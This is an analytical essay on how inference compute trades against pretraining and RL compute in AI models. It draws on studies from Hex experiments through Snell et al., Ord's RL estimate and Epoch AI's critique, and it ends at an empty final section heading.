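For most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or skills, Villalobos and Atkinson expected one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, they expected two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace about two of training compute.

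In early 2025, Ord inverted the first rule, citing both their report and Jones. He wrote that one order of magnitude of inference compute is often worth between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining compute, and used 0.7 orders of magnitude as a rule of thumb. At that rate, three orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.1 of pretraining, so a 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth roughly a 100-fold increase in pretraining. His later *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives the rate in that form and uses it as one step in an estimate for RL.

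The next table extends each measured rate to 100 times more training.

| Measurement | Inference for training | At the same rate, 100 times more training equals |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 for 10 | 225 times more inference |
| Hex, weak players | 40 for 10 | 1,600 times |
| Hex, strong players | 13 for 40 | 24 times |
| Sampling, expensive checking | 28 for 10 | 800 times |
| Sampling, cheap checking | 1,000,000 for 1,000 | 10,000 times |
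| Pruning, largest models | 10 for 5 | 700 times |
| Scaling policy | 5 for 16 | 15 times |

The results for weak players in Hex, sampling with expensive checking, and pruning are all within a factor of two of 1,000. None of these trades covered more than about a tenfold change in training, so the figures in the last column assume the same rate holds over a further tenfold change. Sampling with cheap checking covered the full hundredfold range, but its rate varied along the fitted curves. A 100-fold change in training compute traded for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold change in inference compute at low scores, and for about a 1,000-fold change near perfect accuracy.

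Jones's result does not fit the quoted figure of 1,000 well. If 15 times more search is equivalent to 10 times more training, then 225 times more search is equivalent to 100 times more training, which is less than a quarter of the quoted figure. The experiment also could not have shown the effect of 1,000 times more search on a single network, because the largest search was only 512 times the smallest.

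The rule also fails in reverse. It implies that 100 times more training compute would cut the inference compute per answer by a factor of 1,000. Scaling policy, the most widely applicable way of making that trade, would cut it by a factor of 15 even if it worked over such a long range, and the range Villalobos and Atkinson give for it ends at a factor of 5.

Other writers have taken a different rate from the same report. Epoch AI rounded it to one order of magnitude of training for one of inference when working out how developers should divide their compute, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) similarly assumes that doubling training makes up for halving inference. The rounding has little effect on Epoch AI's conclusion that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference, since the best split under Ord's rate is 60% for training and 40% for inference instead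 of half and half. It matters more for forecasts of capability, because a model with 100 times more inference compute would perform as if it had 100 times more training compute under the one-for-one rate, but only about 22 times more under Ord's.

### From board games to language models

A Hex program can simulate every move it considers exactly, and the rules determine who has won. A language model writing an essay or a business plan has no such simulator, and often no reliable way to tell a good result from a bad one. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Noam Brown, who built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, said that the ways of using more inference in poker and Go were relatively specific to each game, and that a general method for language models was an open question. In his later lecture *RL for LLMs*, given when he was at OpenAI, Brown presented o1's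 chain of thought as the answer.

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no rate for chain of thought, because at the time developers either used it or didn't, with no setting to vary. A few months later, Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated that prompting a model to reason step by step used about 10 times more inference and was worth more than 9 times the training compute on many tests. This is close to one for one, and better than the factor of 4.6 that Ord's rate would give for the same increase. They compiled the estimate from other researchers' results and had limited confidence in any single figure. It also covers only one step, from short answers to longer ones, so it doesn't indicate what another tenfold increase would bring.

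Training also means something different in Hex. AlphaZero learns entirely from its own games, so all of its training is RL. Jones therefore compared inference compute with RL compute, and the experiment included no pretraining. AlphaZero also starts from random play, while a language model starts RL with what it learned from trillions of tokens of text. A rate measured in Hex could therefore be wrong for either stage of a language model's training.

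The general pattern is better supported than the specific numbers. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rises smoothly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't unique to Hex. For language models, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of GPQA Diamond scores, written during a fellowship at MIRI, can be compared directly with the old rates. The best models trained with about 10^24 FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens to match what the best models trained with about 10^25 achieved with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. This is almost the same as Jones's rate of 15 times more inference compute for 10 times less training compute, probably by coincidence. If the less-trained models were also about 3.2 times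 smaller, as the 20-token rule would suggest, they used only 4.5 times more inference FLOPs.

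## Inference against pretraining on problems of different difficulty

Most of the rates so far come from average scores over a whole test, which can hide differences between questions. Extra inference might make up for missing pretraining on most of the questions and do almost nothing on the rest. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) split the comparison by difficulty in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They asked whether a developer with about 14 times more compute for training and running a model should pretrain one with 14 times more parameters or let the existing one work longer on each question. The answer depended on how hard the question was for the smaller model and on how many questions the model would have to answer.

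### Difficulty as a success rate

The smaller model was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023, and the questions were 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it. To measure difficulty, they had the model answer each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions by success rate into five equal bins, from easiest (bin 1) to hardest (bin 5). These bins predicted the value of extra inference better than the difficulty levels people had assigned to the problems.

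The model could use extra inference compute for search or for revisions. For search, the researchers trained a verifier, a second model that scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. To get training data for it, they had PaLM 2-S* finish each partial solution 16 times and checked how often it succeeded. In beam search, the model writes many versions of the first step, keeps the quarter that the verifier rates highest, writes four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N complete solutions independently and uses the verifier only to choose among them.

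To teach the model to revise its answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They picked a last wrong answer that closely resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes instead of starting again. Its answers improved on average with each revision, even after more than four rounds, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore chose its final answer from the whole sequence, using a verifier or a majority vote.

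The best method differed by difficulty bin. On easy questions, a single long chain of revisions worked best, while hard questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Beam search beat best-of-N in bins 3 and 4. In bins 1 and 2, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier overrated, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. Choosing the best method for each bin took up to four times less compute than best-of-N to reach about the same accuracy. In bin 5, no search method made much progress, even with 256 attempts.

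One possible reason is that repeated sampling often fails to produce a correct answer when the model's success rate is very low. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 256 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one correct answer. That chance falls to 23% at a success rate of 0.1%, and to 2.5% at 0.01%. Even when one attempt is correct, a verifier still has to pick it out from 255 wrong ones.

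### Matching the FLOPs

Snell and colleagues gave both options the same total compute to make the comparison fair. N is the number of parameters in the smaller model, D_pretrain is the number of tokens in its training text, and D_inference is the number of tokens it would generate over its whole period of use if it answered each question once. Under the 6ND and 2N approximations, the smaller model's total compute is then 6N·D_pretrain + 2N·D_inference. A model with M times more parameters, trained on the same text and generating the same number of tokens, takes M times as much compute.

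Suppose the developer keeps the smaller model and multiplies its inference by k. The totals are equal when

6N·D_pretrain + k × 2N·D_inference = M × (6N·D_pretrain + 2N·D_inference).

Dividing by 2N·D_inference and rearranging gives

k = M + 3(D_pretrain/D_inference)(M − 1).

The first term is M because each token from the larger model takes M times as much compute, so the smaller model can generate M times as many. The rest is the pretraining compute that the developer saved, spread over all the questions the model will answer. Snell and colleagues write R for D_inference/D_pretrain, so for M = 14 the formula becomes k = 14 + 39/R. They tested three values of R.

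| R | Inference for the smaller model, compared with one answer | Compared with one answer from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

If a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, generated 100 billion tokens a day, it would reach R = 0.16 in a little over two days and R = 22 in about ten months.

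### Difficulty and volume of use

On easy and medium questions (bins 1 to 3, and sometimes 4), the smaller model with extra inference usually scored higher than the larger model answering once. At high R, extra inference was still better on easy questions, but pretraining was better on harder ones. In bin 5, extra inference helped very little, and pretraining was more effective.

Difficulty and volume affect this result in different ways. R determines how many attempts fit in the compute budget, but not how many points the smaller model gains from a given number of attempts. Where the score is still rising with more attempts, going from 16 to 258 times more inference can move the smaller model from behind the larger one to ahead of it. In bin 5 the score hardly rises, so the extra inference makes little difference. For a forecaster who wants to know what an existing model could do on a single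 important problem, R is close to zero and volume hardly matters, but difficulty still matters.

Each comparison also puts a limit on the exchange rate. If the smaller model wins with 16 times more inference, 14 times more pretraining is worth less than 16 times more inference on those questions. If it loses with 258 times more inference, the extra pretraining is worth more than that, or no amount of inference can match it. By Toby Ord's rule of thumb, that one order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, 14 times more pretraining is worth about 43 times more inference. The smaller model needed less than this on the easy questions, and on the hardest even far more wasn't enough, so no single rate could fit them all.

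### What the comparison leaves out

Snell and colleagues tested one model on one kind of problem. With 100 questions per bin, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between bins could be due to chance.

Several choices favoured inference. The larger model gave only one answer, though it could also have made several attempts and taken a vote. The main comparison sorted questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. Sorting by the verifier's average score worked similarly, although with search some of the benefit disappeared at large budgets. Both ways of sorting took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget, and the FLOP totals left out both this sampling and the fine-tuning.

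Another choice made pretraining look worse at high inference volume. The larger model had 14 times as many parameters but was trained on the same amount of text. With the same pretraining compute, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have increased parameters and text by about 3.7 times each, producing a model that takes much less compute to run. In general, if pretraining compute increases 14 times and the model becomes m times larger, the same derivation gives k = m + 39/R. The table shows how much inference compute the original model could then use.

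| Use of 14 times more pretraining compute | R = 0.16 | R = 0.79 | R = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 times more parameters | 258 times | 63 times | 16 times |
| 3.7 times more parameters and text | 247 times | 53 times | 5.5 times |
| 14 times more text | 245 times | 50 times | 2.8 times |

When inference volume is low, choosing between a larger model and more training text hardly affects the inference budget. At R = 22, if the developer spends all the extra pretraining compute on text, the matching inference budget is 2.8 times the baseline instead of 16 times. Whether extra inference would then do worse than extra pretraining depends on how much the added text improves the model, which the experiment did not test.

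### Small models trained for longer

Roberts and colleagues, who looked for the best model under fixed training and inference budgets, studied this option directly. Their Train-to-Test scaling law, or T², extends the Chinchilla formula with a term for the number of attempts k:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c.

L measures how far the model is from solving a task. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct, averaged over all questions. G and c are two more constants fitted to data.

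An inference budget C allows k = C/(2N) attempts, so the last term becomes G(2N/C)^c, which grows with model size. Chinchilla's formula has no such term, so the optimal model is always smaller under T² than under Chinchilla's rule.

A second version of the law predicts the share of questions solved, which depends on how success rates vary across questions as well as on their average. Suppose a model's average success rate is 10%. If every question has a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts will solve 65% of them. If the model always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 10%. Roberts and colleagues therefore model the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and let its shape change as pretraining improves the model.

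They fitted both versions to 85 models trained on more typical amounts of text, then trained 21 more on far more text to test the predictions. Both versions predicted somewhat better performance than the new models achieved, with average errors of 2.8% for the first and 8.4% for the second. At equal training and inference budgets, the best new model beat the best model trained on a typical amount of text on all eight tasks.

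The best model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9%, while a model with 455 million scored 27.3%. By the 6ND formula, the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion, or 21 per parameter. The inference budget allowed 27 attempts for the small model and two for the larger one. Small models also did best after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the recommended amount of extra training text was then somewhat lower. Shen and colleagues found a compatible pattern in chess, where models of a fixed size solved more puzzles with more pretraining, both in one attempt and in 16.

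The T² experiments are less informative about hard problems. They count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a perfect checker that uses no compute and favours models that make many attempts. Although the tasks were simple enough for models under a billion parameters, the best scores on one set of science questions were 0.14% and 0.07% before fine-tuning. In the first version of the law, an increase in attempts reduces L by the same amount for every model, however weak, so the law can't represent a bin where more attempts help a strong model but not a weak one. The forecasts for large models reach 10^25 FLOPs, more than five orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run in the data.

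### Equal-score curves from a single training run

T² compares many separately trained models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) instead compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during pretraining, by how much inference each needs to reach the same score. It uses the published checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, an open model. These all have 32 billion parameters, so their training compute differs only because they were trained on different amounts of text.

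The test consisted of school-level word problems, each followed by a worked solution containing a deliberate mistake. The researchers added the word "Wait," to prompt the model to reconsider, and adding it a second time gave weaker checkpoints another chance to match the stronger ones. They plotted training compute (6ND) against inference compute (2N per word generated) for several target numbers of correct answers. For each target, checkpoints with more training needed less inference compute.

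These curves confirm the direction of the trade in a language model before any RL, but they are less useful for estimating the exchange rate. The problems were easy apart from the planted mistakes, and two prompts to reconsider cover only a small range of inference compute. The researchers also left out one checkpoint that did not fit the pattern.

In a separate test on harder problems, the same study had models correct their own wrong answers to problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute was 0.32, compared with 0.84 for the planted mistakes. This is weak evidence that more pretraining helps less with this kind of correction, because the 32-billion-parameter model had only 50 such problems and a correlation does not measure the size of the improvement.

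Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, worked out a case simple enough to show mathematically how difficulty can change the trade. Their model has to find the hidden weights in a linear equation from examples. Each training prompt contains n examples, and when tested, the model improves its estimate over k steps. The expected error is at most about

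d × (1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k),

where d is the number of weights and H measures difficulty. H is high when the examples contain little information about some of the weights.

For a fixed error bound, the number of inference steps needed, k, is inversely proportional to the logarithm of 1 + n/(1 + H), where n is the length of the training prompts and a larger H means a harder task. Raising n from 10 to 100 cuts k by a factor of 3.5 when H = 9 and by a factor of 9.6 when H = 999, so making up for a given cut in training takes a larger increase in inference on the harder task. The harder task also needs about 70 times as many steps when n is 10. Javanmard and colleagues also show that extra steps can make the result worse when training has not covered the skills a task needs. These factors can't serve as exchange rates for language models because n measures prompt length, not training compute.

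### Reasoning models at equal compute

Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to revise its answers. Reasoning models now revise their answers within a single chain of thought, which raises the similar question of whether a small model that reasons at length is better than a larger one that answers directly.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained smaller models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4%, slightly more than the 53.6% of a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly. But answers with reasoning were about seven times as long on open-ended tasks, so at 2N FLOPs per token, the 3-billion-parameter model used about 1.5 times as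 much inference compute as the larger one.

Across 18 tests, larger models that answered directly were usually the better choice at equal compute. Reasoning became competitive on open-ended tasks, particularly in models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, reasoning needed far more compute to reach the same score, about ten times more in one programming test. The training totals include only fine-tuning because all the models were already pretrained. Including pretraining would make the larger models less attractive, especially if the developer did not plan to use them much.

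*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for small models. Among 19 open models, some with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched others with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less inference compute in total. The models differ in age and training, which probably explains some of the small models' advantage.

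On the easier mathematics tests in this comparison, scores levelled off below 10^16 FLOPs per question. On competition problems and graduate-level science questions, they levelled off at higher budgets. Prucs and colleagues take this as a sign that extra inference can't solve problems beyond a model's abilities. Each point on their charts is a different model or a different setting of one, so the charts don't directly show where any one model reaches its ceiling. Nearly all the models also used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, so a high average budget partly reflects long failed attempts.

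Longer reasoning goes with better answers for some models and questions but not others. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared short and long answers to the same questions. On hard questions, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when its answer was long and 22% when it was short, while DeepSeek's R1 was right 48% of the time when its answer was long and 61% when it was short. On easy questions, short answers were more accurate for all eight models. A model may write more because it hasn't found a solution, so these figures don't show how accuracy would change if a developer forced it to stop earlier or continue for longer.

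They also found that beam search either did not help or made results worse on competition mathematics and science questions. Their version kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, while Snell and colleagues used a trained verifier. The newer result is therefore a reason not to assume that every kind of search will help, but it does not overturn the earlier finding.

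### Memory and training for many attempts

The 2N approximation, already too low for long texts, also leaves out memory reads. For each new token, the chip must read stored data about all the earlier ones, and modern chips calculate much faster than they read memory. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converts this reading into equivalent FLOPs and estimates that, for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, handling the earlier text takes 10 to 1,000 times as many as the calculations that 2N covers.

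This hurts small models most. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes to store the data for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times more parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. On competition mathematics, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that a developer should first move to a model of about 14 billion parameters, and only then spend compute on longer reasoning or more attempts. For another model family, the threshold was 7 billion. Counting FLOPs alone had made smaller models look like a good choice over a much wider range. Some methods read only part of the stored data, so the threshold will change with the software and hardware.

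The return on inference compute also depends on how a model is trained after pretraining. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on MATH in different ways. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for becoming more certain of answers it would already find within a few attempts. Their method puts more weight on problems the model would otherwise probably miss even after 64 attempts.

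The model trained this way solved 13.5% of problems in one attempt, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary model. With 64 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, it solved 67.6%, compared with 59.8%. With only 32 attempts it reached 59.3%, about the same as the ordinary model with 64. Both models had the same pretraining, so the change in fine-tuning alone halved the inference needed for that score.

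## Inference against reinforcement learning: Toby Ord's estimate

The rate of 10,000 times more RL for 100 times more inference comes from Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Ord applied the ratio of slopes to charts that OpenAI had published to present its reasoning models, and ran no experiments of his own. AI companies often keep such data confidential, so outsiders have had little else to work with.

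### The two o1 charts

OpenAI published two charts with o1 showing the share of AIME problems that the model solved in a single attempt, one against RL compute and the other against compute per answer. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord judged that each covered almost exactly a 100-fold range. In a revised version from November 2025, Ord reproduced a later copy of the charts on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts of compute, and these marks confirmed his estimate.

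Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. An AIME exam has 15 problems, so these gains amount to about nine more problems solved with inference and about five more with RL. The slopes are 30 points per order of magnitude for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord treated the RL slope as half the inference slope, so using 100 times more inference compute gives the same gain as using 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute.

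Without rounding, the ratio of the slopes is 1.82 instead of 2, and the answer is about 4,300. That difference is no larger than the error from reading a chart by eye. If RL really added 30 points instead of 33, the same calculation gives 10,000, and if it added 36, about 2,200. The o1 chart also shows RL gaining only 33 points, so the calculation has to extend the line by another 1.6 OOMs to reach a 60-point gain.

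### Four orders of magnitude of RL

OpenAI's launch video for o3 in April 2025 showed a longer training curve. It uses a different version of AIME and covers o1 over three OOMs of RL compute, then o3 over one more. The score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM. At that slope, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times as much RL compute. This is better evidence than the o1 chart because the data cover the whole gain.

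It is still not a clean measurement of RL. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the company raised both training compute and inference-time reasoning about tenfold. If o3 wrote longer answers in the upper part of the curve, some of the gain there came from inference, and RL alone would need more than 7,400 times the compute. But part of the curve lies above 80%, where scores usually flatten, so the slope in the middle is probably a little steeper than 15.5 points, which would lower the figure.

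The inference slope of 30 points also comes from the o1 chart, so dividing it by the o3 slope mixes two versions of the exam. Ord defends using this slope by saying that it is common. He found it for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on a mock AIME, and found roughly the same slope for several families of OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. He acknowledges that other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one.

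### Comparing finished models

By Ord's rate, a model with ten times more RL than an older model should match its scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord checked this on OpenAI's charts of score against tokens, where o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs.

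These comparisons extend beyond AIME, but they are weaker evidence about RL. Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He wrote that the gap would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute, so the comparison is consistent with his rate but doesn't test it. A new model may also have better pretraining, data and other improvements. Ord had warned earlier that month, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that comparing released models credits RL with all of these. If these other improvements account for part of the threefold saving, RL alone saved less, and its true rate is worse than 10,000 for 100.

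The gap between two lines is also hard to read precisely enough for such a large extrapolation. If ten times more RL cuts tokens by a factor of 4, then 100 times more inference is worth about 2,100 times more RL. If the factor is 2.5, the same increase in inference is worth about 106,000 times more RL.

Ord had no comparable training curves for other companies. He argued that their models perform about as well as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much more from RL. This is weak support, since two companies could reach similar scores with very different amounts of RL compute.

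### One kind of problem

Every RL training curve in the estimate comes from AIME, and Ord knew of no curves that OpenAI had published for other tests. The RL slope is therefore based only on short competition problems whose answers a program can check. The curves don't show how much RL the same gain would require on a task that takes weeks or has no exact check.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports large gains in programming but doesn't plot them against compute. Extra RL on programming problems raised o1's rating on Codeforces, a contest website, from 1,673 to 1,807, and an early version of o3 reached 2,724. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 22.8 points more than o1. If that version of o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute was larger than on AIME. Calculating an exchange rate would also require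 knowing how SWE-bench scores rise with inference compute, and separating the effect of RL from that of any other changes between the two models.

The same paper gives an example of RL replacing sampling. The version of o1 that scored 213 points at the 2024 informatics olympiad chose its submissions from at least 10,000 candidates per problem. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with about 1,000 candidates per problem, submitting the 50 that used the most reasoning. During RL, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and compare its output with that of a faster one, so each attempt included some of the checking that o1's designers had programmed by hand. OpenAI reports neither the RL compute nor the tokens per candidate, so the example shows only the direction of the trade between RL and inference compute.

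### How much of the gain came from longer answers

In an earlier essay, Ord asked how much of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from RL itself and how much came from the longer answers that RL trained them to write. Answering this requires comparing a reasoning model with the model it started from. Ord used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he assumed started from the October 2024 release of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6.

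Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the tokens it used and drew a straight line through them. He used the line to estimate what the reasoning model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. The older model scored slightly lower than this estimate. Ord attributed that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
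|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times more tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed roughly half of the same improvement to RL and half to inference, by comparing the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off. But, as they noted, Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the older model in that mode, so the half they attributed to RL included some of the effect of inference, which Ord's method corrects for.

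The estimate also has weaknesses. The mock AIME score starts so close to zero that a straight line is probably wrong there, although Ord found that RL still contributed much less than inference with every S-curve he fitted. If Sonnet 3.7 also benefited from better pretraining, that explains part of the gap at equal length, and RL contributed even less.

The 28-point gain on MATH needed both RL and inference, because the older model had not learned to make good use of 30 times more tokens. Ord credits the gain to inference because the developer pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. That is a sensible way to account for costs, but it doesn't mean that the older model would have gained 28 points from more tokens without RL. In *How well does RL scale* (2025), an online discussion of the later essay, a reader made a related objection, arguing that the purpose of RL is to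 reach scores that no amount of inference could reach before. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive. His point was that most of RL's benefit therefore comes with a higher cost per use.

The MATH and GPQA results also show that the inference slope varies between benchmarks. On MATH, using 30 times more tokens raised the score by 28 points, or about 19 points per OOM. On GPQA Diamond, a 15-point gain took more than ten times as many tokens, so the slope was below 15 points per OOM. If RL added 15 or 16 points per OOM on GPQA, as it did on AIME, scaling RL and scaling inference would be about equally effective there. Without an RL curve for GPQA, nobody outside the companies can tell whether this is the case.

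### From 10,000 to a million

To put RL on the same scale as pretraining, Ord used the early GPT models as a measure of progress. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. His estimate of the RL compute that would give an equally large improvement has two links:

1. 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference. This is the shorthand he took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson.
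2. 1,000 times more inference is worth 1,000², or 1,000,000, times more RL. This is the AIME rate, extended by another OOM of inference.

Ord estimates that scaling up pretraining compute by 2 orders of magnitude is equivalent to scaling up inference compute by 3 or RL compute by 6. He calls this an educated guess. It combines a rate measured mostly on board games and older programming systems with one measured on AIME, which assumes that both rates describe the same kind of capability.

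The table shows the factor by which RL compute would have to grow under other assumptions. The rows vary the amount of inference that is equivalent to 100 times more pretraining, and the columns vary the ratio of the inference slope to the RL slope.

| Inference worth 100 times more pretraining | Ratio 1 (equal slopes) | Ratio 1.82 (o1 charts, unrounded) | Ratio 2 (Ord) | Ratio 2.5 (RL adds 12 points per OOM) |
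|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (one for one) | 100 | 4,300 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 225 times (Jones's rate) | 225 | 19,000 | 51,000 | 760,000 |
| 1,000 times (Ord) | 1,000 | 280,000 | 1 million | 32 million |
| 10,000 times (sampling, cheap checking) | 10,000 | 19 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

Using the unrounded o1 slopes alone reduces the million to 280,000. Replacing Ord's shorthand with Jones's measured rate reduces it to about 51,000. The corners of the table are less plausible than the middle because each requires both assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. Even the middle, though, spans more than a factor of ten.

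Ord has given different figures within that range. In the online discussion he wrote that matching 100 times more pretraining would take 100,000 times more total training compute, a tenth of the essay's figure. A reader named Jacob guessed that RL would turn out to be "a power of 1.5-2 worse" than pretraining, whereas Ord's reasoning implies a power of 3. By Jacob's guess, a GPT-sized step would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL. Jacob expected the slope to improve as developers spent more on good training tasks as well as on compute.

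### When RL stops being cheap

Ord thinks RL was very worthwhile for developers at first, even at a rate of 10,000 for 100, because they started with so little of it that even enormous increases hardly changed total training compute. In his example, RL compute grew from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3. This raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, and it improved performance as much as using three times as many tokens on every answer would have.

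The next table continues that example. At Ord's rate, each tenfold increase in RL compute lets a developer cut inference compute by a factor of 3.2, or 68%, without losing performance. The last column shows the lifetime inference compute, before the cut, at which this saving equals the extra training compute.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute | Lifetime inference needed to break even |
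|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09 times | 0.13 times pretraining |
| From 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| From 1 to 10 | 5.5 times | 13 times |
| From 10 to 100 | 9.2 times | 130 times |

Each row brings the same improvement in capability but requires ten times as much additional training compute as the row above. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold also substantially increases total training compute.

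Ord's example of a company at that point is xAI, whose launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart suggesting that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, in its Colossus data centre. Ord calculated that to increase RL compute a millionfold, xAI would have to replace each GPU with five new data centres the size of Colossus, then run them on five years of the world's electricity production. Strictly, total training compute would grow by only 500,000 times, because RL was half of the total, but this would be hardly more feasible.

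Ord estimated that by late 2025 the leading developers had increased RL compute roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his rate, that increase was worth about one GPT-sized step. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million instead of two.

In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI similarly expects growth in RL compute to slow once it catches up, and then to match the growth of training compute as a whole, roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase in RL takes about 20 months. A GPT-sized step takes about ten years if it requires a millionfold increase, and between six and seven if it requires a 10,000-fold one. The uncertainty is much smaller in years than the factors in the sensitivity table suggest.

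### Epoch AI's objections

In February 2026, Epoch AI published a response in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's. The author recommends treating the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt" but accepts much of Ord's case. The author agrees that if a model can already solve a task by using more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL, and that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs. The author even thinks Ord may have underestimated inference, because his estimates mostly vary the length of the reasoning and leave out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best. Including those methods could push the ratio of slopes above 2.

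The objections concern the RL side. The author notes that the axes are unlabelled, that there are few points, and that RL results often depend on details outsiders can't see. In his November version, Ord had largely answered the objection about the o1 axes, since an exchange rate needs only relative amounts of compute, but he had not added any points to the lines.

A more serious objection is that the slope depends on how the developer does RL. Khatri and colleagues found that their recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If better methods doubled OpenAI's slope from 15 points per OOM to 30, scaling RL would be as effective as scaling inference. The 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would fall to 100-fold, and the million-fold increase to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI's author notes that these experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the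 results may not carry over. OpenAI's method for o1 may also have been better than GRPO, which would leave less room for improvement.

The author also doubts that OpenAI was trying hard to make RL efficient when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the cost. The author expects that developers have made considerable progress since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. This is plausible, but the post includes no newer training curve from a leading developer to support it. Either way, the age of Ord's data is a problem for a forecast made now, because his newest RL curve comes from a model released in April 2025.

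Since o3, developers have also put much of their RL effort into areas other than mathematics and programming. That training may do little for a model's AIME score even if it makes the model far more useful. In that case, dividing the gain on AIME by the growth in total RL compute would make RL look less effective than it is. The rest of the response argues that inference costs are less of a burden than Ord suggests, because the price of a given level of capability keeps falling.

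### Ord's later position

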